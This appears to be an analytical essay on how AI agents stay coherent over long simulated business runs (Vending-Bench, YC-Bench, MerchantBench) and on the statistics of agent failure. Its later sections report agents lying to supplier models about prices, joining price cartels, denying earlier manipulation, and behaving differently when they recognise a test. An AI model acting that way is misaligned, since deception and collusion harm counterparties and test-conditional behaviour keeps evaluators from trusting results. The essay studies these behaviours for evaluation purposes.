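With only five runs, luck can strongly affect the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated data to show that the usual error bars, which assume a large sample, are too narrow for small tests and sometimes include impossible values. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run of five, and the usual formula puts its true success rate between −15% and 55%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend instead, gives 4% to 62%, which is too wide to show whether the model almost always fails or succeeds more than half the time.

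### The delivery that had not arrived

The logs are more informative than the scores, because most of the collapses begin in the same way:

1. The agent orders goods and receives an email with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it takes the goods to be in the storeroom. The delivery may not come until later in the day.
3. It tells the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the goods are not in the inventory.
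4. The agent settles on a wrong explanation, such as a dishonest supplier or a failed business.
5. It acts on that explanation and does not check the storeroom again.

A person could have corrected this by waiting for the delivery confirmation email or checking the inventory again in the afternoon. The fourth step turns the slip into serious incoherence, because everything the agent does afterward responds to a problem that does not exist.

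In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent also misread the rules and thought that ten days without sales meant failure. It decided to close the business and save its remaining money. The simulation has no way to close a business, so the $2 fee continued, and the agent, believing it had shut down, treated the charges as theft. It wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an automated cyber financial crime, but the simulation had no reply programmed. When the harness prompted the agent to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that only crimes were occurring. Its later replies were written as entries in a crime database and then as a notice from the laws of physics, and the last of the run's 1,076 messages was blank.

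The most famous breakdown in the study barely shows in the agent's dollar score. The agent put the stolen funds at $24, exactly twelve daily fees, and its remaining money at $476. That $476 is also Sonnet's worst net worth in the table, and it is higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku's average. Simulated time moves forward only when the agent uses its tools, so an agent that only writes angry replies also stops paying fees.

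Other agents drew different conclusions from poor sales or a missing delivery. In Sonnet's second-shortest run, the agent had not understood how to stock the machine but blamed its location. It looked into permits for a new spot, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

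A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that its supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In one email it demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The arithmetic was correct, including $154 for 77 days of location fees at $2 a day, and the items added up to the total. The model could still do sums, so a general loss of ability is a poor explanation for its behaviour. It was acting on one false belief, which checking the storeroom again would have corrected.

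The worst o3-mini run went wrong twice. The agent first made the usual mistake about a delivery and looked for someone who could resolve it. Later it stopped writing its commands in the format that the harness can carry out. It kept announcing in ordinary prose that it would move on to the next day, and nothing happened for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. In the published log, the harness's reminders alternate with the agent's replies, so the agent made some 650 attempts. It was clearly able to use its tools, since it had done so for hundreds of messages before that. As the loop continued, reminders and failed replies filled more and more of the 30,000 tokens it could see.

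In the 2025 interview, Petersson accepted that the repeated reminder might be one reason agents spiral. He did not think this spoiled the test, because a model that can be confused by something so small is far from superintelligence, and the test was meant to find that out. His defence is fair if the test is measuring how robust the models were, but weaker if it is estimating how long an agent would last in a working business, where an engineer would probably have made the harness respond to a missing command with an example of the correct format.

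Some agents did recover. At message 245, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began to tell a story about itself in the third person, in which it listlessly checked its inbox. There it noticed that the supplier had sent an email it had already seen after its attempt to fill the machine, so the goods had arrived after all. The agent asked the sub-agent to restock and went on to make some sales.

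The agent discovered the date 836 messages after declaring failure, a gap of over two fifths of the longest possible run. The lapse may have been much shorter in simulated days, because little time passes while an agent only talks. This run could therefore be acceptable if agents are allowed one day to correct a mistake, but it would be a serious failure if they are allowed a hundred messages.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting money and the daily fee, with five runs of GPT-4o mini for each setting. Agents that started with $100 sold far fewer items because they had less time to place an order before the fees used up their money. Starting with $2,500 helped slightly, though the results varied too much for a firm conclusion. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales. The agents without a fee appeared to get stuck in a loop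 of waiting for the next day, so financial pressure may have helped keep them working.

### Was the memory too small?

An agent that sees only its last 30,000 tokens might fail because it has forgotten something. To test this, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Surprisingly, the agents with more memory did worse, although they used their note-taking tools about as often as the others. But the test covered only one model, and its results varied greatly from run to run, so the order of the three settings could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't separate two effects of a larger window, which preserves more facts but gives the model more text in which to overlook them.

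Their other test compared two averages across each model's runs: the day the agent's context window filled up and the day its sales stopped.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
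| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |

The correlation between the two dates is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson took this as a sign that the breakdowns are not caused by memory limits, but nine data points are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative relationship, a strong positive one or none.

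The correlation also depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation among the remaining eight rises to 0.81, but that isn't good evidence that full windows cause failure either. An agent that does more each simulated day both fills its window and uses up its message allowance on earlier dates, so the two dates would tend to be correlated even if memory made no difference.

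There are better reasons to doubt that long inputs alone caused the decline. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, far more than the 30,000 they received, and performance also declined in the runs with only 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its input had stopped growing.

Old text also begins to disappear once the window is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows filled, three of them within a week. The timing is consistent with agents failing because they lost important text, but also with a mistake about a delivery that had nothing to do with memory. Comparing the date the window filled with the date sales stopped in each run would be more informative than comparing averages, which cannot show which came first in any particular run.

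Backlund's view seems to have shifted. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a June 2026 podcast interview, he recalled that almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench was that very full context windows crashed the models. He added that labs were not yet training models for long contexts at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's conclusion, and the paper's data are not enough to tell which account is right.

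### What "days until sales stop" measures

The person was still selling when the session ended, so their figure of 67 days until sales stop is censored and isn't a time to failure. The table is therefore not evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed coherent for 35 days longer than a human would.

The agents' scores also depend on how many messages they use per simulated day, because runs are limited by messages but scored in days. An agent that uses 30 messages a day reaches the limit around day 67 and cannot score much higher, however well it is doing. One that uses ten a day can reach day 200. Some of the difference between models' scores therefore comes from their rate of message use.

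Suppose, as an invented example, that two of Sonnet's five runs had stopped selling, on days 5 and 15, and that the other three were still selling when they reached the message limit on days 150, 160 and 180. The plain average is 102 days, the same as the published figure. If we count the three runs that were still selling as censored, there are two failures in 510 days, so the mean time to failure is 255 days, assuming a constant hazard. If all five runs had stopped selling on those days, 102 would be correct. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the average alone, but they could with a survival curve for each model.

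Sales are also an imperfect sign of what the agent is doing. A full machine can keep selling for days after the agent has lost track of the business, which makes the failure seem later than it was. Other runs never made a sale. If the four failed runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash count as zero days, its average of 15 days implies that the remaining run lasted about 75, so no run lasted close to 15. Some of the early failures may not be losses of coherence, since the weaker models were occasionally unable to order from a supplier.

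The message limit affected the money score as well. By August 2025, Andon Labs had added newer models to the leaderboard, and xAI's Grok 4 was in first place. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok 4 had discovered the value of the tool that waits for the next day. It used fewer messages per day, so its best runs lasted perhaps three times as long and it had far more time to sell. Nobody had told the models about the 2,000-message limit. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, estimated from the leaderboard that Grok 4 had made around four times as much money as the person in about five times as many days, so their daily earnings would be comparable. Petersson agreed that earnings per day might be the more interesting measure. Backlund thought Grok 4 was also good at dropping an approach that wasn't working, though he said its earnings had levelled off later in the run.

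By then, Andon Labs had begun to rank models by their worst run, because Petersson thought the frequency of very bad failures was more telling. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged $968, more than the person's $844, but ranked lower because its worst run ended at $444. The person ranked third, but had an advantage over the models because they played only once and had no worse run to count. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each made a profit in all five runs, a clear improvement on February's models, but five successes out of five are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

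The test's successor runs for a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Backlund told Latent Space that current models survive the year "all the time", but Shi and colleagues found that several agents in their online store still did less and less over the months.

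## What do the newer simulated businesses show, and do they still measure coherence?

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2 in 2025. It keeps the first simulation's $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee, but a run now lasts a simulated year, regardless of how many messages the agent writes. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs' page *Vending-Bench 2*. A slide from the company's talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026) shows about 2,000 turns for a run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent benchmarks on the chart.

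Running the business is also harder than in the first version, because Andon Labs added problems it had met while running real vending machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, and even honest ones haggle. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds. But agents also have better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The score is now the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count, and the agent learns this from its instructions at the start.

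Some of these problems test memory as well as business sense. To notice that a supplier has changed its terms, an agent must compare today's invoice with a price it agreed to days or weeks earlier.

By September 2026 the leaderboard listed 63 models. The table shows some of them, together with later results.

| Model | Mean final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
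| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | September 2026 |
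| Grok 4.3 | $35 | September 2026 |

Each average comes from only five or six runs, so small gaps between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, and the uncertainty on Opus 5's score is more than eight times that. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than the uncertainty on Astra's score. But the large gaps are real. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money, while Grok 4.7 ended with 21 times what it started with.

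### What the balance measures when no agent collapses

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

The steady rate is a real change from early 2025, when agents stopped issuing commands or waited after wrongly concluding that their business had failed. It is weaker evidence of coherence in the full sense, because an agent can also repeat useless actions at a steady rate. The other trait, buying at low prices, mostly reflects skill rather than coherence.

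If every run reaches day 365, models can't be compared by their time to collapse. Even so, six survivals out of six are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 39% a year, and a tighter bound requires more runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so a hundred runs would cost about $10,400 with Sol or $81,000 with Astra.

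What still separates the models is profit, which is roughly

units sold × (selling price − purchase price) − fees and refunds.

The balance reflects both forgetting and poor business skills. An agent can sell fewer units because it forgets to restock or because it has poor judgement about snacks, and it can pay too much because it forgets an agreed price or because it negotiates badly.

Rivals also affect how much an agent earns. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. Andon Labs ran four of these games with three of the September models. GPT-6 Sol won three games and averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. Claude Opus 5.5 made 12% less and Grok 4.7 made 25% less. Price competition is enough to explain these drops, so they aren't evidence that the agents became less coherent.

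Agents can also raise their profit by deceiving the language models that play the suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

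Deception of this kind requires coherence, since the agent has to know the true prices to misstate them all by the same fraction. But in an email, a lie can look just like a memory lapse. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context window at the time, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. The same distinction matters for older anecdotes. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had steered its Arena rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The agent might have been lying or might have lost the earlier messages by then, and a reader would need the log to tell which.

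A high score does not require dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in September, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and earned less than its predecessor. Behaviour also varies between models in ways the balance doesn't measure. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement on earlier Claude models in this respect and Claude Fable 5 as a step back.

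### The agent that had read the paper

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and within a week it ranked twelfth at running a vending machine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's achievements include solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Andon Labs reported that the agent, Fable 5.2, knew it was in a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on the result, the agent remembered reading in the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, it assumed the event was staged. It treated a customer's complaint as an exam question and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also ordered in amounts too small for the wholesale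 discount and bargained weakly, paying 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Its memory was also inadequate. Andon Labs considered its reluctance to take risks only part of the explanation for its result.

Fable 5.2's balance was 42% below Gemini 4 Carbon's, and the purchase prices alone could account for much of that gap. Suppose a can sells for $2.50 and a good negotiator buys it for $1.00. An agent that pays $1.40 and sells just as many cans makes 27% less, because its profit per can is $1.10 instead of $1.50. Fable 5.2's rank also makes its result seem worse than it was, because it earned 78% more than Fable 5.1 and would have come fourth on the September leaderboard.

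This case complicates measuring coherence because the agent was right that its suppliers were fake and that the rules included bankruptcies and demands for refunds. Acting on a true belief is coherent by definition, but an agent that treated real customers this way would be badly mistaken about its situation. A simulation can't show whether the agent would make that mistake in a real shop.

Contamination means the model saw material about the test during training. A newcomer to the vending business has to find out how sales respond to price, whereas Fable 5.2 could recall the form of the rule. The early collapses are also well known, so a model that has read about agents looking for a delivery too early in the day may avoid that mistake without being any better at avoiding unpublished ones. Contamination therefore tends to make an agent seem more coherent than it would be in an unfamiliar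 business.

Test recognition, the other problem, can push the score either way. If *q* is the share of runs in which an agent treats its world as a test, then

measured score = *q* × S_test + (1 − *q*) × S_real,

where S_test is its average score when it thinks it is in a test and S_real its average when it thinks the business is real. The bias is *q*(S_test − S_real), and its sign depends on what the agent does with its suspicion. Fable 5.2 seems to have become timid. In February, Andon Labs had thought it likely that Claude Opus 4.6 had also worked out that it was in a simulation, but according to the news story *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), that model responded by pursuing short-term profit ruthlessly. Both accounts are interpretations of what the agents wrote, without a comparison group.

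*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) makes such a comparison for a different kind of behaviour. In a task designed to tempt the model into a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative, and it tested only one added sentence and no long runs. Still, a drop of 27 percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

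We know more about how often models recognise tests than about what difference it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so S_test − S_real was unknown even as *q* rose from model to model.

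This undermines comparisons over time on Vending-Bench 2. If newer models recognise the test more often, rising scores partly reflect how models behave when they suspect a test. The instructions may make recognition easier, since they tell the agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year. An evaluator could estimate the effect by running the same agent with and without a sentence about testing in its instructions, and could reduce contamination by changing the product, the city and the demand rule. Andon Labs has also begun a test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents start real businesses.

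### YC-Bench: a startup with dishonest clients

He, Jain and colleagues (2026) argued in *YC-Bench* that their simulation was immune to contamination because its setting was new. That was reasonable for the models they tested in April 2026, but they also published the code, settings and full instructions, so these may be in the training data of models built since then.

The agent runs a startup with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. Each turn it can accept contracts, assign staff and move the clock to the next event. Finishing a contract brings in money and builds trust with the client, which reduces the work on later contracts by up to half. It also raises the salary of everyone who worked on it, so the payroll keeps growing. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee.

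About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts one of their contracts, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. These clients are unlabeled and pay well, so the agent has to learn who they are from its own failures. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of history, so to remember anything for longer, the agent has to write it on a scratchpad, which it is shown at every turn.

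He and colleagues ran each of twelve models three times. Five models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows the six models whose results He and colleagues discuss most fully.

| Model | Mean final funds | Bankrupt runs | Scratchpad notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
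| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

The paper calls scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Across all twelve models, the rankings by number of notes and by money have a correlation of about 0.66, which is substantial for so few models. The correlation doesn't show that notes caused the success, since a stronger model may both write more notes and choose better contracts. GLM-5 also earned more than GPT-5.4 with a quarter as many notes.

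The contents of the notes are more useful than their number, because they show directly whether an agent's actions fit its own earlier decisions. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether the staff could finish a contract in time, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them, and it averaged about seven at once over the whole run. An employee on seven contracts works on each at a seventh of the normal speed, and 41% of the run's failed contracts would have succeeded with the full staff assigned.

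Forgetting is a poor explanation, since the rule was on the scratchpad, which the model saw at every turn. He and colleagues instruct every agent to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet was following their instructions when it broke its own rule. They do not discuss this conflict. The instructions do not excuse Sonnet for skipping the feasibility check.

Grok 4.20 wrote that its money would last only another month. With six days' money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. Gemini 3 Flash had no rules to follow and repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted twelve contracts from dishonest clients and failed all twelve, but earned enough from other contracts to survive. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which usually followed its list of clients to avoid, accepted a contract from one of them in August of its weakest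 run.

He et al. conclude that coherence is a sequence of perceiving, recording, retrieving and acting, and that different models fail at different steps. The idea is useful, but YC-Bench tests retrieval only lightly because the harness automatically shows the agent its notes. In a real business, the agent would have to know which of thousands of notes to look for.

### MerchantBench: activity and money come apart

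Shi and colleagues tried to measure coherence separately from profit in MerchantBench, their simulated online store. Each of eight models ran the store three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. The simpler harness, ReAct, supplies little beyond the store's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, adds planning tools, code execution and a fuller memory.

The simulation uses a year of records for 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale site. Expected orders for a product in a given hour are

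*D* × *w* × *r* × *ℓ* × (*p* / *p*_ref)^(−ε),

where *D* is the product's real demand that day, *w* spreads it over the hours, *r* depends on the store's rating, *ℓ* is how visible the listing is, and the last factor lowers sales when the price *p* is above the reference price. Two of these terms punish neglect. A new listing becomes fully visible after two weeks and then fades, to about 46% after another hundred days. If the store's rating falls from just above 3.8 stars to just below, every product loses a fifth of its orders. An agent that stops working therefore goes on selling for months, but less and less.

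Shi and colleagues use the Sustained Window Rate to detect idleness directly. The agent has 60 chances to act in every 30-day period. For each period, they calculate the share of chances in which the agent used at least one of the store's tools, and the metric is the lowest share in the run. Qwen3.7-Max scored 11.1% in the simpler harness, so in its worst 30-day period it used a tool on about seven of its 60 chances.

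| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Sustained Window Rate | Tool calls | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 | 9,442 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22.2% | 1,366 | 1,929 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66.1% | 4,831 | 3,251 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99.4% | 7,257 | 996 |
| Fixed rules, no model | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 | 1,605 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 11.1% | 815 | 925 |
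| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6.6 | 30.6% | 660 | 450 |

The richest agent was idle for most of its worst month, and the most active agent earned less. Across the 16 combinations of model and harness, the correlation between the Sustained Window Rate and final net assets is only about 0.31. A program with no language model, which uses a daily market report to replace products that have stopped selling, was active on every occasion and beat six of the 16 combinations. Steady activity is not enough to run a business well, which is a reason for caution about Andon Labs' similar finding.

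Changing the harness affected the results as much as many changes of model would. The Hermes harness raised average net assets by 53% and nearly tripled those of Qwen3.7-Max. However, Qwen3.7-Max's first place is uncertain because the standard deviation across its three Hermes runs was 55% of their mean.

The human figure comes from three people who had never run an online shop and who each completed the simulated year in five real days. The best agent earned 27.3% of their average. Inactivity can explain at most part of the gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol in the simpler harness made nearly as many tool calls as the people did. It earned about 38 yuan per order, compared with their 23, but took only a tenth as many orders. The people moved into more expensive products as their cash grew, and went back to cheap, fast-selling ones when an experiment did poorly. Several of the models stayed in much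 the same price range all year.

Shi and colleagues call such failures to adapt a loss of strategic coherence, and define operational coherence as keeping up the daily work. The evidence for an operational decline is good. In the simpler harness, Qwen3.7-Max acted on 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter and 23% in the last, while checks on suppliers grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls. It had stopped looking for new products and was mostly reacting to problems.

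Strategic coherence is harder to tell apart from business skill. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, though demand for each product was independent. Its range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. This false belief fits the definition of incoherence well because it persisted through months of contrary evidence. But an agent that never tries expensive products may have been equally cautious from the start. Handing the store to a fresh, fully informed copy of the model on day 300 would help to separate a loss of coherence from a lack of business skill.

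### The environments side by side

Some newer simulations are still hard to survive. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where an agent runs a startup for 500 simulated days, most leading models struggle to reach the end without going bankrupt. Simulations also differ in how much chance they involve. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models write the suppliers' emails in both versions of Vending-Bench, so an agent can get different replies in two runs even if it acts the same way in both. YC-Bench follows fixed rules once the starting conditions are set, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between runs to the agent.

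| Environment | Clock | Length | Score | Failure signal | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Simulated days, cut off by a message limit | 2,000 messages | Net worth, including stock | Day sales stop; bankruptcy | The message limit caps selling time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated days | 365 days, 3,000–6,000 messages | Bank balance | Bankruptcy; falling tool use | Survival is close to its limit; money has no fixed limit |
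| YC-Bench | Jumps to the next event when the agent chooses | One year, hundreds of turns | Company funds | Bankruptcy; breaking its own written rules | No fixed limit; best average $1.27 million |
| MerchantBench | Simulated hours, with a chance to act every 12 | 365 days, 730 chances to act | Net assets | Store closure; low Sustained Window Rate | No fixed limit; humans earned 3.7 times as much as the best agent |

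Bankruptcy is a late sign of failure in all of these simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule on turn 8, when it still had most of its $200,000, so an evaluator who waited for the money to run out would date the failure months after it began. YC-Bench's logs would allow a much earlier measurement because they give a turn number for each note and each action that contradicts it. An evaluator could count the turns from the first rule to the first costly breach that the agent doesn't correct, and use that count to compare models even when none of them goes bankrupt.

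## Does the chance of success fall steadily as steps accumulate?

To forecast whether an agent will succeed on a run longer than any tested so far, we need to know how the risk of failure changes during the run. The simplest assumption is that the risk stays constant.

### One reliability for every step

Suppose a job takes *H* steps, an agent does each step correctly with probability *r*, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If the steps are independent,

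P(success) = *r* × *r* × … × *r* = *r*^*H*.

Each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, which is why this is known as the geometric law. The chance falls to one half after

*H*₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln *r*

steps. That is 69 steps for an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, 693 steps at 99.9%, and about 6,900 at 99.99%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 7,257 tool calls in its simulated year of shopkeeping. For an even chance of a faultless year, it could afford only one uncorrected error in about 10,500 calls.

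The same law works in continuous time. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the share of runs still intact at time *t* is

S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), with a half-life of ln 2 / λ.

The tea shop's hazard of 0.024 per day gives a half-life of 29 days. If the hazard is constant, a shop that has survived its first 29 days has an even chance of surviving the next 29, because its risk of failing each day doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted.

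Wang and colleagues treat the geometric law only as a baseline, because real agents sometimes recover and their errors are not independent. The general formula gives each step its own hazard λ_t:

S_N = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N).

The geometric law is the special case in which the hazard λ_t is constant. It underestimates the chance of success on long runs if the hazard falls during a run, and overestimates it if the hazard rises.

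### Ord's half-life

The best-known argument for a constant hazard comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, reanalysed results from METR, a research organisation that had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and the horizon for any other success rate *p* follows from it:

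T_p / T₅₀ = ln *p* / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 15% as long, and the 99% horizon is 1.5% as long. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. An agent that succeeds half the time at eight-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes.

This also answers Ord's question of why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

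Ord thought an exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard, fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not test the fit formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, his formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while his formula makes them 3.1 times shorter.

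The formula fits human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

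### Counting steps instead of minutes

Human working time is an indirect measure of how much an agent has to do. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) tested the geometric law on the number of steps itself. Nine models attempted four kinds of artificial task at up to five lengths, from 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. Three of the tasks were keeping account balances up to date, following a variable through a series of reassignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, and each link revealed only the next. A program checked every answer exactly, so the scoring did not depend on a model's judgement.

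Mittal compared three shapes for each of the 36 combinations of model and task: a geometric decline, a straight line, and a threshold where success holds up and then drops. The geometric decline fitted best in 28 of them. Because the comparison included only these three shapes and at most five lengths per combination, it can rule out a straight line more easily than a chance of failure per step that slowly rises or falls.

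The ToolQA results fit the law only loosely. Under that law, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, so the rate at 8 steps predicts the rate at 16.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
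| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The three strongest models' success rates fell abruptly at 16 steps, to well below what the law predicts. Qwen2.5-7B appeared to improve as the chain grew longer, but this is probably noise. Every percentage Mittal reports for this task is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each entry comes from only 15 runs.

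The models are also small or old. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and agents built on current models routinely work for thousands of steps. Mittal's reliability figures are therefore out of date. The shape of the decline is the more lasting question. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of the longer runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises during a run.

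Lower accuracy late in a run doesn't show that agents become more error-prone if errors persist, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from them. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 5 and carries the error forward, all its later balances will be wrong too. Its accuracy in the last third of the run will be zero even if the hazard, the risk of making a first mistake at each step, never changed. Mittal also reports that first errors tended to come about a third of the way through. A constant hazard would put the average first error there if about 88% of runs went wrong, so this timing isn't evidence of a rising hazard either.

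### The projection that does not match its formula

Mittal also used the geometric law to project success on longer jobs. The average reliability per step was 0.61, and the projected success rate was 0.42 at 8 steps, 0.33 at 20 and 0.24 at 100. But under the geometric law, a reliability of 0.61 per step gives a success rate of only 0.02 at 8 steps (0.61⁸) and practically zero at 100.

A likely explanation is that Mittal calculated *r*^*H* for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. Averaging the reliabilities first and then raising that average to the power *H* gives a very different answer when tasks differ in reliability. If half the tea shop's jobs are simple, with a reliability of 0.99 per step, and half are fiddly, with 0.80, the average reliability is 0.895.

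| Steps | Simple jobs | Fiddly jobs | Average of the two | 0.895^*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 51% | 33% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.001% | 30% | 0.4% |
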